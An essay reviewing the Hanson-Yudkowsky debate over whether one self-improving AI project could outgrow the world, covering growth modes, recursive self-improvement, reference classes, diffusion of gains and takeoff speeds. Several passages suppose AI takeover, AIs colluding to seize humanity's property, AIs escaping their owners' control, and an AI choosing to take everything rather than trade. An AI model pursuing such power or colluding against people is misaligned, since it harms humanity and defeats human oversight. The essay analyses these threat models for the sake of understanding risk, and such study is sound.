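# Does History Rule Out One AI Project Outgrowing the World?

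## Hanson's argument that nothing has outgrown the world

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for several weeks on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they then shared, about how machine intelligence would arrive. Yudkowsky expected "foom", a very fast rise in an AI's capability, driven by the AI improving itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of a live debate the two held in 2011.

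Yudkowsky remarked that most critics of his scenario objected to the "fast" part, while Hanson objected to the "local" part. In a local takeoff, one project or system pulls far ahead of the rest of the world combined. In a global takeoff, many firms, countries and AI systems speed up together through trade and copying. The difference affects how people should prepare. If one system ends up more powerful than all others, getting its values right determines most of what happens next. But if many systems have similar abilities, one well-designed AI does nothing to control the others, and Hanson thought controlling them would take strong global governance.

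On 18 November 2008, in a post called "Setting the Stage", Hanson gave a less than 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to give it more than 10 percent. Hanson's estimate did not cover emulations, or "ems", which are computer copies of real human brains and which he thought were more likely to be the first machine intelligences. The two men agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century and that its impact would be almost without precedent.

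Hanson also expected growth to speed up dramatically. He divided the deep past into four "growth modes", long periods of steady growth that each end when a faster one begins: animal brains (starting about 600 million years ago), humans (2 million), farming (10,000) and industry (200). From their spacing, he guessed that another might already be due. The transition would take a few years at most, and the world economy would then double every week to month. It now doubles about every fifteen years, so he was forecasting growth 180 to 780 times as fast. His forecast was tentative, and when Yudkowsky pressed him, he put the chance that the series would break down at between a quarter and a half.

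### The record and the reason for it

Hanson reached his low figure by taking the outside view, which means forecasting from the record of similar cases rather than from what is special about this one. The forecaster picks a set of past cases, called the reference class, and counts how often the event happened among them to get a base rate. Hanson's cases were earlier teams, firms and places that had found a better way of doing things. Some grew very rich, but he saw no firm, city or nation that had grown until it could do without the rest of the world. He wrote that he "can't recall a time when such sudden small team power came from" tools that rapidly improved one another, though he granted that small teams had at times gained disproportionate power in other ways.

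Hanson based the 1 percent on what economists who study growth had learned about innovation, not on a tally. He concluded from their work that a suddenly superpowerful AI was "pretty unlikely".

A run of zeros might be luck, or might only mean that few have tried, so the argument needs a reason to expect more zeros. Hanson had given one in a 1999 essay, "Dreams of Autarky", and he posted extracts from it during the debate. Autarky is economic self-sufficiency. A living cell makes most of what it needs, and small tribes came fairly close to doing so. People in a modern economy specialise and trade, and each part of the world builds on advances made in all the others. Hanson granted that small isolated groups have become more capable over time, but so have small connected groups, which remain far ahead. He suspected that futurists forget this because they still picture home as the self-sufficient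 tribe in which humans evolved. They imagine space colonies that supply their own mass and energy, yet hardly anyone wants to found a self-sufficient town in Antarctica or under the sea, which would be easier.

Hanson concluded from this that anyone who believes in local takeoff has to assume two things. The first is that progress in some field depends only on advances within that field, which a small group can keep producing at will. The second is that great progress in that field alone is enough to take over the world.

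However, a company could depend on others for chips and electricity and still outgrow them all. Dependence prevents this only if the suppliers gain as the company gains. Hanson included this among the forces that narrow the gap between competitors, because when firms need inputs from each other, some of the winner's gain goes to its suppliers. We can't tell from the history of trade alone how large that share would be for an AI project.

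### UberTool, Engelbart and the city

Hanson had opened the exchange on 12 November with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp. Tools help people improve other tools, sometimes in a circle where A improves B, B improves C and C improves A. When the circle is short and the help is strong, the whole set improves quickly, which Hanson called a storm of mutual improvement. He wrote that such storms usually die out, and that no more than three in human history had been big enough to change the world's growth rate.

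Hanson's hypothetical company, UberTool, tells a venture capitalist that it has found a set of tools ready for such a storm of mutual improvement. It plans to sell a few minor patents, keep its main improvements to itself, and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It will reveal itself only when its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance. The plan is the foom scenario without AI, so anyone who would reject UberTool but finds foom plausible needs to explain what difference AI makes.

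Hanson compared it with the real case of Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart published a plan to use computer tools to make better tools, and then for many years led a skilled team that carried it out. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. In Hanson's account, Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone that computer tools could improve each other, and also foresaw what those tools would look like. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools had not made its members radically more productive, even at improving the tools.

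Hanson argued that a few key insights are seldom enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which accumulate slowly across a large community of builders and users. He doubted that traveling forward in time to watch a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much.

Engelbart is a single case, and he never suggested that his team might take over anything. Hanson picked him as the nearest match he knew of, so his case is a reasonable test of whether a head start in self-improving tools is worth much. But Engelbart may have failed because he didn't have many outside users, or because, as Yudkowsky would argue, better tools didn't improve the toolmakers' own brains.

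In February 2010 Hanson made the argument satirically in a post called "Is the City-ularity Near?" Land in and around New York, an area equal to a square 52 miles on a side, was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002. Hanson reckoned this at over 30 percent of the developed world's land value, though the figures he gave come to about 27 percent. Nearly all of that value comes from how the city is organised, which nobody understands very well. Hanson imagined some geniuses discovering a deep mathematical theory of cities and using it to design a perfect one. Everybody pays trillions to move in, and the geniuses spend the money on better theories and eventually on a war machine that enslaves mankind. Nobody worries about this, Hanson wrote, because nobody believes in such a theory. He thought that cities and minds both work well when a great many details are right, and that redesigning either from scratch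 is a bad bet because the details depend on one another.

This argument will not persuade a reader who thinks a mind is quite unlike a city. At the live debate the next year, Hanson again brought up New York and said its excellence lies in thousands of little things. Yudkowsky answered that intelligence is more like a car, a machine with a design and a function, and that a better design makes the whole machine better. Much of the argument from history depends on which comparison is more accurate.

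### Winners and losers in each growth mode

Hanson also thinks the gap between winners and losers has narrowed over time. It was as wide as it could be when life began, since the form of life that now covers the Earth seems to have removed every trace of any other. The first humans left the other apes far behind, and chimpanzees could neither copy them nor work alongside them well enough to share in the gains. But people who took up farming and industry later than others still gained a great deal.

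Hanson thought the change happened mainly because information leaked much more easily, partly because people shared more standards. When competitors can see what the leader is doing and build things in roughly the same way, they copy the leader and the gap closes. He took this as a good sign for the next transition.

A trend drawn from four events is weak evidence, and it matters more whether the trend's cause will still be at work. Second movers in farming and industry had the same kind of brain as the people they were copying, whereas chimpanzees had a different kind from humans. Rival AI projects might be like neighbouring countries in the industrial revolution, or the leader might soon be to the others what humans were to chimpanzees. Yudkowsky raised the older cases under the second Engelbart post, asking what set Engelbart apart from the two occasions on which someone *had* taken over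 the world. He added that he did not mean farming or industry.

### Later versions of the argument

In a post of 10 December 2008, impatiently titled "What Core Argument?", Hanson estimated how much growth the claim he was resisting would require. To go from unimportant to ruling the world within a week, an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or sixty doublings. About ten of those orders of magnitude account for the number of humans, whom the AI must outweigh together, and the rest for its starting far below a single human. Sixty doublings in a week is about one every three hours.

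Yudkowsky rejected the figure. He expected some years of building up to a critical point, then a gain of two to six orders of magnitude before the AI had advanced nanotechnology, and more after that. The next day he added that a foom lasting two years would serve his argument as well as one lasting a week. Over two years, even Hanson's sixty doublings would come about once every twelve days, which is within the range Hanson expected for the world economy. The remaining strange feature of Yudkowsky's scenario is that only one party would be growing that fast.

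In the same post, Hanson criticizes the mathematics of foom. If a model includes only two things that speed each other up, its equations will go to infinity. Real economies contain dozens of such loops along with many sources of diminishing returns, and together these have nearly always produced steady exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate.

The live debate took place in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had of theirs. The audience began 45 to 40 in Yudkowsky's favour and ended 33 to 32 in Hanson's, with many more undecided. Afterwards Hanson wrote that everything turned on "how chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking were. If a few huge ones remained, a team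 that found one might use it to find the next before anyone caught up. He gave several reasons for doubting it:

- Research on innovation finds most of the value in many small improvements, and those of wide scope usually need many small ones to support them.
- The changes behind humans, farming and industry raised the rate of growth without giving the pioneers a sudden leap in ability.
- Older AI researchers regarded most new architectures as rearrangements of earlier ones.
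- Douglas Lenat, who built the self-improving program Eurisko that Yudkowsky admired, had concluded from it that AI lacked knowledge more than it lacked architecture.
- Successes in AI tended to come when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods harder.

This moved the weight of the case from economic history to a claim about AI research, where evidence could arrive much sooner.

In 2014, after reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Hanson asked how one project could improve software faster than everyone else put together when everyone else was already trying. Better software helps people write better software, but this is true outside the project as well as inside it. A project that hides its work keeps rivals from building on it, but also forgoes the income that would pay for its own growth. Hanson compared imagining such a project to someone in the year 1000 hearing that "industry"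 is coming and will involve iron and coal, and picturing a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square. He did think a sudden leap was plausible for brain emulations, because an emulation that almost works is of little use.

Hanson came to call the crux "lumpiness", meaning how far progress arrives in a few large pieces. Yudkowsky had pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that discarded all human knowledge of Go and played better as a result. Hanson replied in 2018 that one large earthquake should not much change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes are distributed, although two in a row would be stronger evidence. He also proposed a test based on citations, which are spread among papers in nearly the same way in almost every academic field. If machine learning is unusually lumpy, a few of its papers should take an unusually large share. He soon noticed that citations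 might follow a paper's rank within its field instead of the size of the advance, in which case every field would look alike however lumpy it was. He thought that unlikely and suggested looking at patents too. In 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he repeated the point about citations and put human-level AI at least a century away.

Hanson (2019), in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, considered a different kind of lump, a single AI system that does many tasks. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed that advanced AI would take the form of many separate services, each with a narrow task, and that building better AI would be one of those tasks. Drexler's critics replied that a single unified agent would be more efficient, and Rohin Shah noted that in deep learning, systems trained as one piece had been beating systems assembled from parts. Hanson thought this reasoning repeated an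 old mistake. Marx and Engels had expected capitalism to end in a few giant firms, but most scholars now think it would not do so even without regulation, because a firm gains from making something itself only when the work needs close coordination or is hard to write a contract for. The parallel is useful because it suggests checking whether the parts of a mind need constant, tight coordination. If they do, the economics of the firm would predict a large lump.

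When ChatGPT revived the worry, Hanson (2023), in *AI risk, again*, still forecast a faster growth mode but softened the numbers. He expected a transition lasting about a decade, some time in the next few centuries, after which the economy would double every few months or faster. He now conceded that a single underlying innovation had probably set off each of the human, farming and industrial revolutions, but maintained that large parts of the world had taken off together each time. He also listed the conditions that a foom must meet all at once. The venture must keep others from using its discovery throughout the burst. Its system must surpass everyone in nearly all important fields, manage its own enormous size, and act as an agent with its own plans. For the outcome to be a catastrophe, the system's values must also drift far from its owners' without their noticing.

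The odds of the items on this list can be multiplied together only if the items are independent, and some probably are not, so the total may be larger than it looks. For example, a discovery big enough to lift one system above all others would very likely be general, and its owners would have strong reasons to guard it. The item about values concerns danger rather than locality, since a project could outgrow the world even with perfectly obedient machines.

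In *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, a podcast conversation, Hanson also compared AI ventures to firms, which are "superintelligences" beside any one person but improve only slowly (Hanson and Hanania, 2023). Competition keeps firms tolerable, and he expected it to do the same for AI ventures so long as each was a small part of the whole. Some would escape their owners' control, as generals sometimes seize a country, but the rest of the world would carry on. Hanson had observed in *Foom update* (2022) that people usually wait for concrete examples of a powerful thing before working out how to control it, and in 2023 he recommended much the same approach for AI. Waiting for concrete failures is sensible if each one is small, as he forecast, but if the takeoff is local, the first failure could affect the whole world.

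## Yudkowsky's reply that self-improvement breaks the comparison

Yudkowsky accepted most of Hanson's history but denied that it applies to a self-improving AI. He argued that no firm, city or nation had ever been able to redesign the human brains it relied on, whereas an advanced enough AI could redesign its own mind.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weak Inside View*, used the example of Moore's law, the doubling of computing power every eighteen months or so. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had extended that curve well past the point where $1,000 buys a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Yudkowsky thought this made no sense, because engineers produce the curve, and all the data come from engineers whose neurons run at the same speed. If minds a million times faster took over the engineering, chips ought to improve faster, but we can't use the old curve to predict how much faster.

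### The level that does the thinking

In "Recursive Self-Improvement", a post of 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky sorted the work that goes into solving any problem into five levels:

- Metacognitive: the process that builds the mind. For humans this is natural selection. For an AI it is the programmers and later, perhaps, the AI itself.
- Cognitive: the work of the mind's own circuitry, most of which people cannot observe in themselves.
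- Metaknowledge: knowledge of how to find things out, such as science and mathematics.
- Knowledge: for example, how gravity works.
- Object level: a particular task, such as designing a bridge.

A firm or a nation can improve its metaknowledge, its knowledge and its bridges, and each improvement helps with the others. But its people still think with the brains that natural selection gave them, which have hardly changed since farming began.

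Suppose programmers ask an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming task, but if the AI's own memory runs on the old algorithm, it can install the new one and start the next task with a better memory. The AI is then improving its own cognition, a job that natural selection did for humans. Yudkowsky called this recursive self-improvement. He thought people underrate it because they can't see their own mental circuitry. His example was that telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment wouldn't work, because they lack the circuitry that humans use to do it.

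Yudkowsky had sketched the idea in June 2008, before the main debate. In that version, history consists of long periods in which some "protected" process, such as natural selection or the human brain, improves other things but is not improved much itself. Occasionally an innovation such as sex or science improves the protected process, and everything afterwards goes faster.

Hanson answered that this theory's predictions about the past look wrong. If it were right, the arrival of human culture should have raised the growth rate far more than farming or industry did, yet the three jumps seem to be of similar size. Writing and scientific thinking should have been the important causes of the later two jumps. But few early farmers could write, and what they wrote did little for farming. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without setting off an industrial revolution. Hanson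 credited the Industrial Revolution to networks of specialists that only a large economy could support.

Hanson's objection weakens Yudkowsky's account of history more than it weakens his claim about AI, because nothing in the past could rewrite its own circuitry at will. Still, we have less reason to trust a theory about the next transition if it ranks the known ones badly.

### The mathematics of reinvestment

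Yudkowsky used a bond to explain the effect of feeding a process's output back into it. If a bond pays $10 a year and its owner spends the money, the total received is $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. If the owner uses each payment to buy more bonds, the payments themselves grow.

In general, let y be what a process has produced so far and t the time. Without reinvestment, output follows some function of time:

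y = f(t)

With reinvestment, what the process has already produced sets the speed at which it produces more:

dy/dt = f(y)

For the bond, y = mt becomes dy/dt = my. Starting from one unit, the solution is y = e^(mt), so the bond's value grows exponentially rather than linearly, as it does with compound interest.

If the original curve is exponential, the result is more extreme. Yudkowsky imagined chip engineers who are themselves software, running on the chips they design. Their first doubling of chip speed takes eighteen months. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes nine months and the one after that four and a half. The total time never exceeds thirty-six months, however many doublings there are. In symbols, dy/dt = e^y has the solution y = −ln(C − t), which goes to infinity at time C. Physical limits would stop the growth before then, and Yudkowsky called the scenario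 unrealistic anyway, partly because the minds in it get faster but not smarter.

A reader of the blog had objected that chip engineers already use computers, which would make Moore's law recursive already. Yudkowsky proposed a test in which Intel's engineers would get either sealed computers from ten years in the future or computers ten years old. He guessed that the doubling time would shift from eighteen months to seventeen with the newer computers or nineteen with the older ones. But if the engineers were running on the chips, hardware six doublings better would make them work sixty-four times as fast. The test is useful because it replaces an argument about the word "recursive" with a measurable quantity.

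He did not offer these equations as a model. He doubted that anyone could solve them to get "anything like a description of a self-improving AI", because real progress would come in jumps, such as when an AI stumbled on a large insight or suddenly got thousands of extra computers. His one firm conclusion was that an AI left to improve itself would either stall or explode. A compiler that optimises its own code gets faster once and then has nothing left to do. Eurisko improved some of its own rules, and the improved rules made a few more improvements before the process stopped. To grow at a comfortable pace, an AI would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which Yudkowsky thought very unlikely.

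The equations also allow growth that neither stalls nor explodes. Suppose the speed of progress is proportional to y raised to some power p. If p is greater than 1, y goes to infinity in a finite time, and if p is exactly 1, y grows exponentially. But if p is one half, y grows as the square of time, and each doubling takes longer than the one before. Steady exponential growth does require an exact value of p, as Yudkowsky said, but slow, sustained growth does not. The main question is how much each improvement helps with the next, and the mathematics does not settle it.

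### What would make the returns fizzle

Yudkowsky's favourite comparison for that question was a nuclear chain reaction. Each neutron in a pile of uranium leads, on average, to k new ones. A burst of neutrons dies away if k is 0.9994 and grows if k is 1.0006. When Enrico Fermi's team started the first critical reaction in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until they shut the pile down after 28 minutes. It rose that slowly only because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that come out late. If k had been 1.0006 without these delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

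Just before this, Fermi's team had been pulling out a control rod in stages. After each stage the neutron level rose and then levelled off, so someone with only those readings would have expected it to level off again. Fermi understood what the neutrons were doing, and he announced beforehand that this time the level would keep rising.

In the 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky restated his case as a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment". Cognitive reinvestment means using intelligence to produce more intelligence, as when an AI improves the algorithms it thinks with. Here k stands for the return on a unit of such work. If k is well above 1 and the delay before each reinvestment is short, the result is an explosion. If k is only slightly above 1, growth is exponential but fairly manageable, like that of the world economy, and Yudkowsky placed Hanson's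 forecast in this category. If k is below 1, the process fizzles out.

Yudkowsky worked out a case in which self-improvement fizzles. Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. If designing better minds is like that, an amount of work w yields an improvement of only log(w), and reinvesting that improvement yields log(w + log(w)), which is hardly any more. If w is a million, the first improvement is about 13.8, and reinvesting it makes the next one larger by roughly one part in a million. People in such a world might well build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but the easy discoveries would be gone, and millions of copies would achieve little more than one. Hiring a human would be cheaper for most skilled work.

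The paper lists evidence on both sides. Chess programs gain rating points steadily as their computing power grows exponentially. The number of scientific papers doubles about every twenty-seven years, yet the world did not obviously change more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. On the other side, Yudkowsky cited human evolution. A human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He argued that if blind selection kept making progress at a steady rate, an intelligent designer should do at least as well.

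When Yudkowsky made a similar argument in 2008, Hanson replied that the factor of four was "far from sufficient" to show that evolution had met no diminishing returns. Yudkowsky himself noted that selection pressure on brains had probably increased over the period, which would hide some of the difficulty. He also noted that evolution, human engineers and AIs almost certainly face different difficulty curves.

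All of this evidence also covers intelligence only up to the human level, whereas a foom requires good returns above it. Yudkowsky expected such returns because human brains have obvious flaws. For example, most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. Hanson answered that knowing about a flaw does not make it easy to correct.

Hanson also denied that feedback was new. In "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans" he listed several loops that growth economists already study. A larger population produces more inventions, which can support a larger population. Cheaper transport allows wider trade, which allows more specialised firms, and some of those firms improve transport. He compared Yudkowsky's argument that self-improvement would either stall or explode to a business plan based on a great many models of demand. The company loses its million dollars in half of the models and makes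 billions in the other half. Investors should not be impressed, whatever share of the models end that way, because hardly any million-dollar investments have made billions.

Yudkowsky replied that his loop is different in kind because the end of the chain feeds back into the design of the mind at the start. He is right that the loops on Hanson's list don't do this, since better transport or a larger population leaves each worker's brain as it was. But many new loops have appeared in economies without causing explosive growth, so Yudkowsky's argument requires his loop to be unusually strong as well as new.

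Yudkowsky also needs the gains from self-improvement to be local, since high returns on reinvestment would speed up every project that could get them. Hanson had complained as early as June 2008 that Yudkowsky's theory did not cover how unequal the transition would be. Yudkowsky's answer depends on whether one AI's improvements can be traded or copied, a separate question from how fast they come.

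### Which past cases count

The disagreement about feedback rested on a disagreement about method. Yudkowsky divided forecasting problems into three groups. When we know precisely how every part behaves, as with a moon rocket, we can calculate a result nobody has seen before. When a problem closely resembles many earlier ones and people tend to be too optimistic about it, as with most projects, the outside view works best. When the causes have changed, the record no longer applies, and the best we can do is reason about the new causes and draw loose conclusions where the evidence strongly favors one side. He called this the weak inside view. An inside view is a forecast from a causal account of the case at hand.

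In 2013 he backed this up with an argument from economics. For years, unemployment in the United States had tended to fall when inflation rose. The Federal Reserve then let inflation rise to reduce unemployment. Employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the old relationship shifted. The economist Robert Lucas concluded in 1976 that a pattern in the data may fail once people act differently, and that forecasters should model the decisions that produce the pattern. This was a good precedent against Hanson because economists had accepted it in their own field.

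Yudkowsky thought history contained two takeovers of the world, neither by a firm or a nation. The earlier was by the first replicating molecule. All its copies together weighed less than any mountain on the young Earth, but some copying errors produced molecules that copied themselves better, and this began the only search for better designs in the universe at the time. Everything now alive descends from that molecule, and there was nothing outside it to trade with. The later takeover was by human brains, because they could design in an afternoon what natural selection would need millions of years to produce. Hanson said he disagreed with nothing important in the replicator story, but he disputed that it was a useful guide to AI.

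Hanson argued in a post called "Test Near, Apply Far" that concepts that seem to explain a distant and unfamiliar event are very easy to invent, so we should trust only those that have already worked on familiar ones. If someone explains the empty regions of deep space by a new kind of matter, we should ask where nearby we could find or make some. Thousands of researchers had tested the concepts of growth economics over decades, while Yudkowsky's "optimization" and "recursion" were mostly his own.

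Yudkowsky asked which concepts, tested before humans existed, would have predicted what humans would do. Hanson conceded that some imaginary observers of that time might not have had enough evidence "to do a decent job". His rule can therefore fail at the kind of event they were arguing about. But this does not make untested concepts reliable, because the observers would also have had many false theories to choose from.

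Yudkowsky also questioned whether Hanson was following the rule himself. Hanson had written a paper applying a standard growth model to an economy of machine workers. The model made labour cheaper as computers improved, but it did not include minds that think faster than humans. Hanson answered that simple models always combine the number, speed and skill of workers into a single quantity of labour. Yudkowsky thought this hid the most important difference, since a hundred times as many researchers would not achieve what the same researchers could with a hundred times as long. Both men were applying concepts to a situation in which nobody had tested them.

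In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky discussed the experiments that had given the outside view its reputation. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When asked when they had finished similar work, they said one day before the deadline. Past finishing times are an excellent guide in this case because the next essay resembles the earlier ones as closely as they resemble one another, which Yudkowsky compared to drawing balls from one barrel.

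No set of past cases is similar enough to machine intelligence to settle the comparison, so people choose different ones. Hanson chose the growth modes. A commenter on LessWrong chose beliefs that a new world is coming, and put their success rate at zero. Yudkowsky said that if he had to play he would choose the origin of life and the arrival of human design. He called the game "reference class tennis" and preferred not to play, because players could tell only afterwards which past event the outcome had resembled. Hanson protested in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion with a single projection. He saw the two views as ends of a scale, and wanted to compare the track records of the concepts each side used.

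A simple calculation shows how much depends on the choice. It is only an illustration, and neither man made it. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that something will happen next time when it has happened s times in n past cases:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

| Past cases chosen | Takeovers (s) | Cases (n) | Chance for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 0 | 1,000,000 | about 1 in a million |
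| Farming and industry | 0 | 2 | 25% |
| Origin of life, human brains, farming, industry | 2 | 4 | 50% |

People who agree on every historical fact can still put the odds at one in a million or at fifty-fifty, because the whole difference comes from what kind of event they consider an AI project to be.

None of the three figures is a forecast. The rule assumes that every case had the same unknown chance of success and that, before we looked at any cases, we thought all chances from zero to one were equally likely. It gives 50 percent with no cases at all, and it gives the same estimate after the four transitions. Those transitions are also a biased sample, because people remember the origin of life and the human brain for having taken over. A million firms provide a lot of evidence about firms, but none of them had an AI that could rewrite itself.

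The figure for firms is also less reassuring than it looks, because it is the chance for only one firm. By the same rule, the chance that at least one of the next million firms succeeds is about 50 percent. Hanson's argument therefore depends less on the count than on whether the need for suppliers would hold back an AI project as it has held back firms.

The dispute had hardly moved by 2023, when Hanson restated his position. A LessWrong contributor replied in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* with a thought experiment about whether a single 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would wipe out humanity. To find out, we would work out the effects of the blast rather than object that economic transitions have always taken years while this one would take minutes. The contributor suspected that people decide whether a trend is relevant by first working out the causes, in which case the trend adds little.

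The example shows that a trend can be irrelevant, but it makes the inside view look more reliable than it is for AI. Physicists have tested their theory of nuclear explosions many times, so a forecast about the bomb passes Hanson's test, as would Fermi's forecast about the pile. Yudkowsky had admitted in 2013 that nobody understood thinking well enough to make a prediction like Fermi's about an AI.

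Hanson replied in the comments that an AI becomes far more intelligent than its rivals only after a foom, so its intelligence cannot explain why its owners failed to notice the early stages. He also said that his critic called historical rates arbitrary but had "no other basis for estimating such rates". The critic answered that simple designs for enormously capable AIs must exist, and asked why the path to the first of them should be long. That may be a reason to think a foom is possible, but it does not provide the rate Hanson had asked for.

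## What keeps a lead in one place and what spreads it

Even with strong returns on self-improvement, one project outgrows the rest only if it keeps most of its gains to itself. But gains tend to spread, a process called diffusion, as rivals buy the leader's technology, copy it, read about it, steal it or hire the people who built it.

In a comment of late November 2008, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky described three landscapes that a technology might have:

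- Smooth: nobody ends up dominating, even if all participants keep their discoveries to themselves.
- Steep: if participants keep their discoveries to themselves, one of them pulls ahead through compound growth and dominates. If they share, even the front-runner controls only a small part of the progress.
- Cliffs: sharing does not help. Participants may trade everything up to some date, and then one of them makes a discovery that lets it take over. Or one leaves the pact and keeps its own results private while still watching everyone else's.

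Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology, which means building things atom by atom, was probably steep, and that AI had cliffs. Hanson worried that expecting a single winner can produce one, because people who expect their rivals to hoard a technology will hoard it too. People can come to see any large technology this way, so he wanted a reason to think that AI favoured a single winner more than earlier technologies had.

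Yudkowsky's reason was partly arithmetic. Suppose a company makes 1 percent of the advances it uses and gets the rest from outside. If it becomes 50 percent better at research, its overall progress speeds up by only half a percent. A company that made all its own advances would speed up by 50 percent and would also reach its next improvement sooner.

Yudkowsky expected future technologies to let a single project do more of the work itself. He guessed that the Soviet Union could not have used a modern computer sent back to 1950 to take over the world, because it had no factories to make more of them. A machine that builds copies of itself from raw materials would not need separate factories. If the researchers were also software running at ten thousand times human speed, a fifty-minute lead would equal nearly a year of research at human speed.

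### Whether AIs can trade what they learn

Hanson argued that chimpanzees failed to keep up with humans because genes hardly ever cross between species. But humans spread inventions to each other through imitation and talk, so he asked Yudkowsky why one AI's discoveries would not soon reach the others.

Yudkowsky answered on 3 December in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality". Two AIs that see an apple for the first time would each form their own concept of it and build further ideas on that concept, so their thoughts would in effect be written in different languages. Even with identical source code, they would need a special language to exchange what they had learned, and with different designs the exchange would be far harder. Programmers in 2008 could get a database of chess games for a new chess program, but they could not buy ready-made chess concepts for it. It was easier to share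 the raw data and let each program learn for itself, and cheaper computing would make that easier still.

Yudkowsky thought the same barrier applied to improvements in code. An AI can change its own program much more easily than it can sell the change to an AI with a different program. A general insight might be worth selling, but the buyer would have to understand AI theory well enough to use it. He expected the takeoff to have begun by the time many AIs could do that.

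Hanson replied three days later in "Shared AI Wins". He wrote that almost every technology first appears in many styles and then settles on one. Early inventors, for example, tried steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. Visionary AI researchers naturally built incompatible systems, but companies selling software try much harder to follow standards and share code. He also thought that an AI would need a vast amount of accumulated knowledge, which he called content, and that loners who start from scratch seldom beat a group that can pool its content.

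The next day Hanson said that the real sticking point was locality, which depended on the power of "architecture", the most important and least modular features of a system. If architecture matters little, AI developers add to a common stock of content and the whole industry grows together. Even twenty successive architectural insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would make it only about a million times more effective, which he thought was nowhere near enough for one project to outgrow the world.

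The two arguments apply to different stages of an industry, Yudkowsky's to research prototypes and Hanson's to products with customers. Which argument applies to AI therefore depends largely on whether a takeoff would start in a laboratory with an unusual design or in a mature industry whose firms all build similar products.

Yudkowsky's argument is also about trade, but a rival can catch up in other ways, such as copying the leader's entire program, which requires no translation of its concepts. Separate systems don't always need translation either. Commenters on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a LessWrong post, pointed out that some neural networks can be combined by averaging their internal numbers, though one objected that this works only for networks that share a starting point and early training.

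Yudkowsky also worried that even if standards let AIs trade improvements freely with one another, humans could not install those improvements. The AIs could then leave humanity behind together and agree to take its property. Hanson answered that AIs would keep the peace among themselves through the same laws that protect humans, and would not want to weaken those laws. A global takeoff therefore spreads the gains among AI projects, but ordinary people share in them only if they own property and the AIs must respect their rights to it.

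### The length of a lead

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether the leading project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, his term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. He compared the time separating the leading project from the next with the length of the takeoff, the rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else begins. If it lasts decades, many projects will go through it together and have time to copy one another. Bostrom thought a takeoff of months or years could go either way.

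Past races give some idea of how long a lead might be. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and the United States launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union. A lead of four months to four years would outlast a takeoff that took a week, but not one that took twenty years.

Hanson's objection in 2014 was that better software helps outsiders too. The calculation below, which neither man made, shows why this matters. If a follower stays a fixed time L behind a leader whose abilities double every D, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D). A four-month lead is then worth:

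| Doubling time | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.26 times |
| 1 month | 16 times |
| 1 week | about 130,000 times |

The last two rows are the ends of Hanson's forecast range for the world economy. If copying still took four months, his growth rates would give the leader an enormous advantage. The takeoff stays global only if the gap between projects shrinks about as fast as the doubling time does. That could happen, because followers would have fast AIs to do the copying, but it is an extra assumption, and it could fail if the leader guards its secrets.

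A project with a decisive advantage might also decline to use it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and did not conquer the world. Bostrom suspected that an AI would be less hesitant than a government, which has to worry about its own officials, its voters and the risk of failure. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI that could get 10 units of what it wants by trading, or 1,000 by taking everything, would take everything.

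### Weaker systems first

The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted that any project would get so far ahead. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse version of any extremely capable AI first. That version will already be useful enough to change the economy, so others will invest heavily and catch up. When the extremely capable AI arrives, many other systems will already be nearly as good.

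Under Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling comes before the first two-year doubling. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, far above anything in the historical record, so "slow" means only that the acceleration comes with some warning. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of the dispute on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

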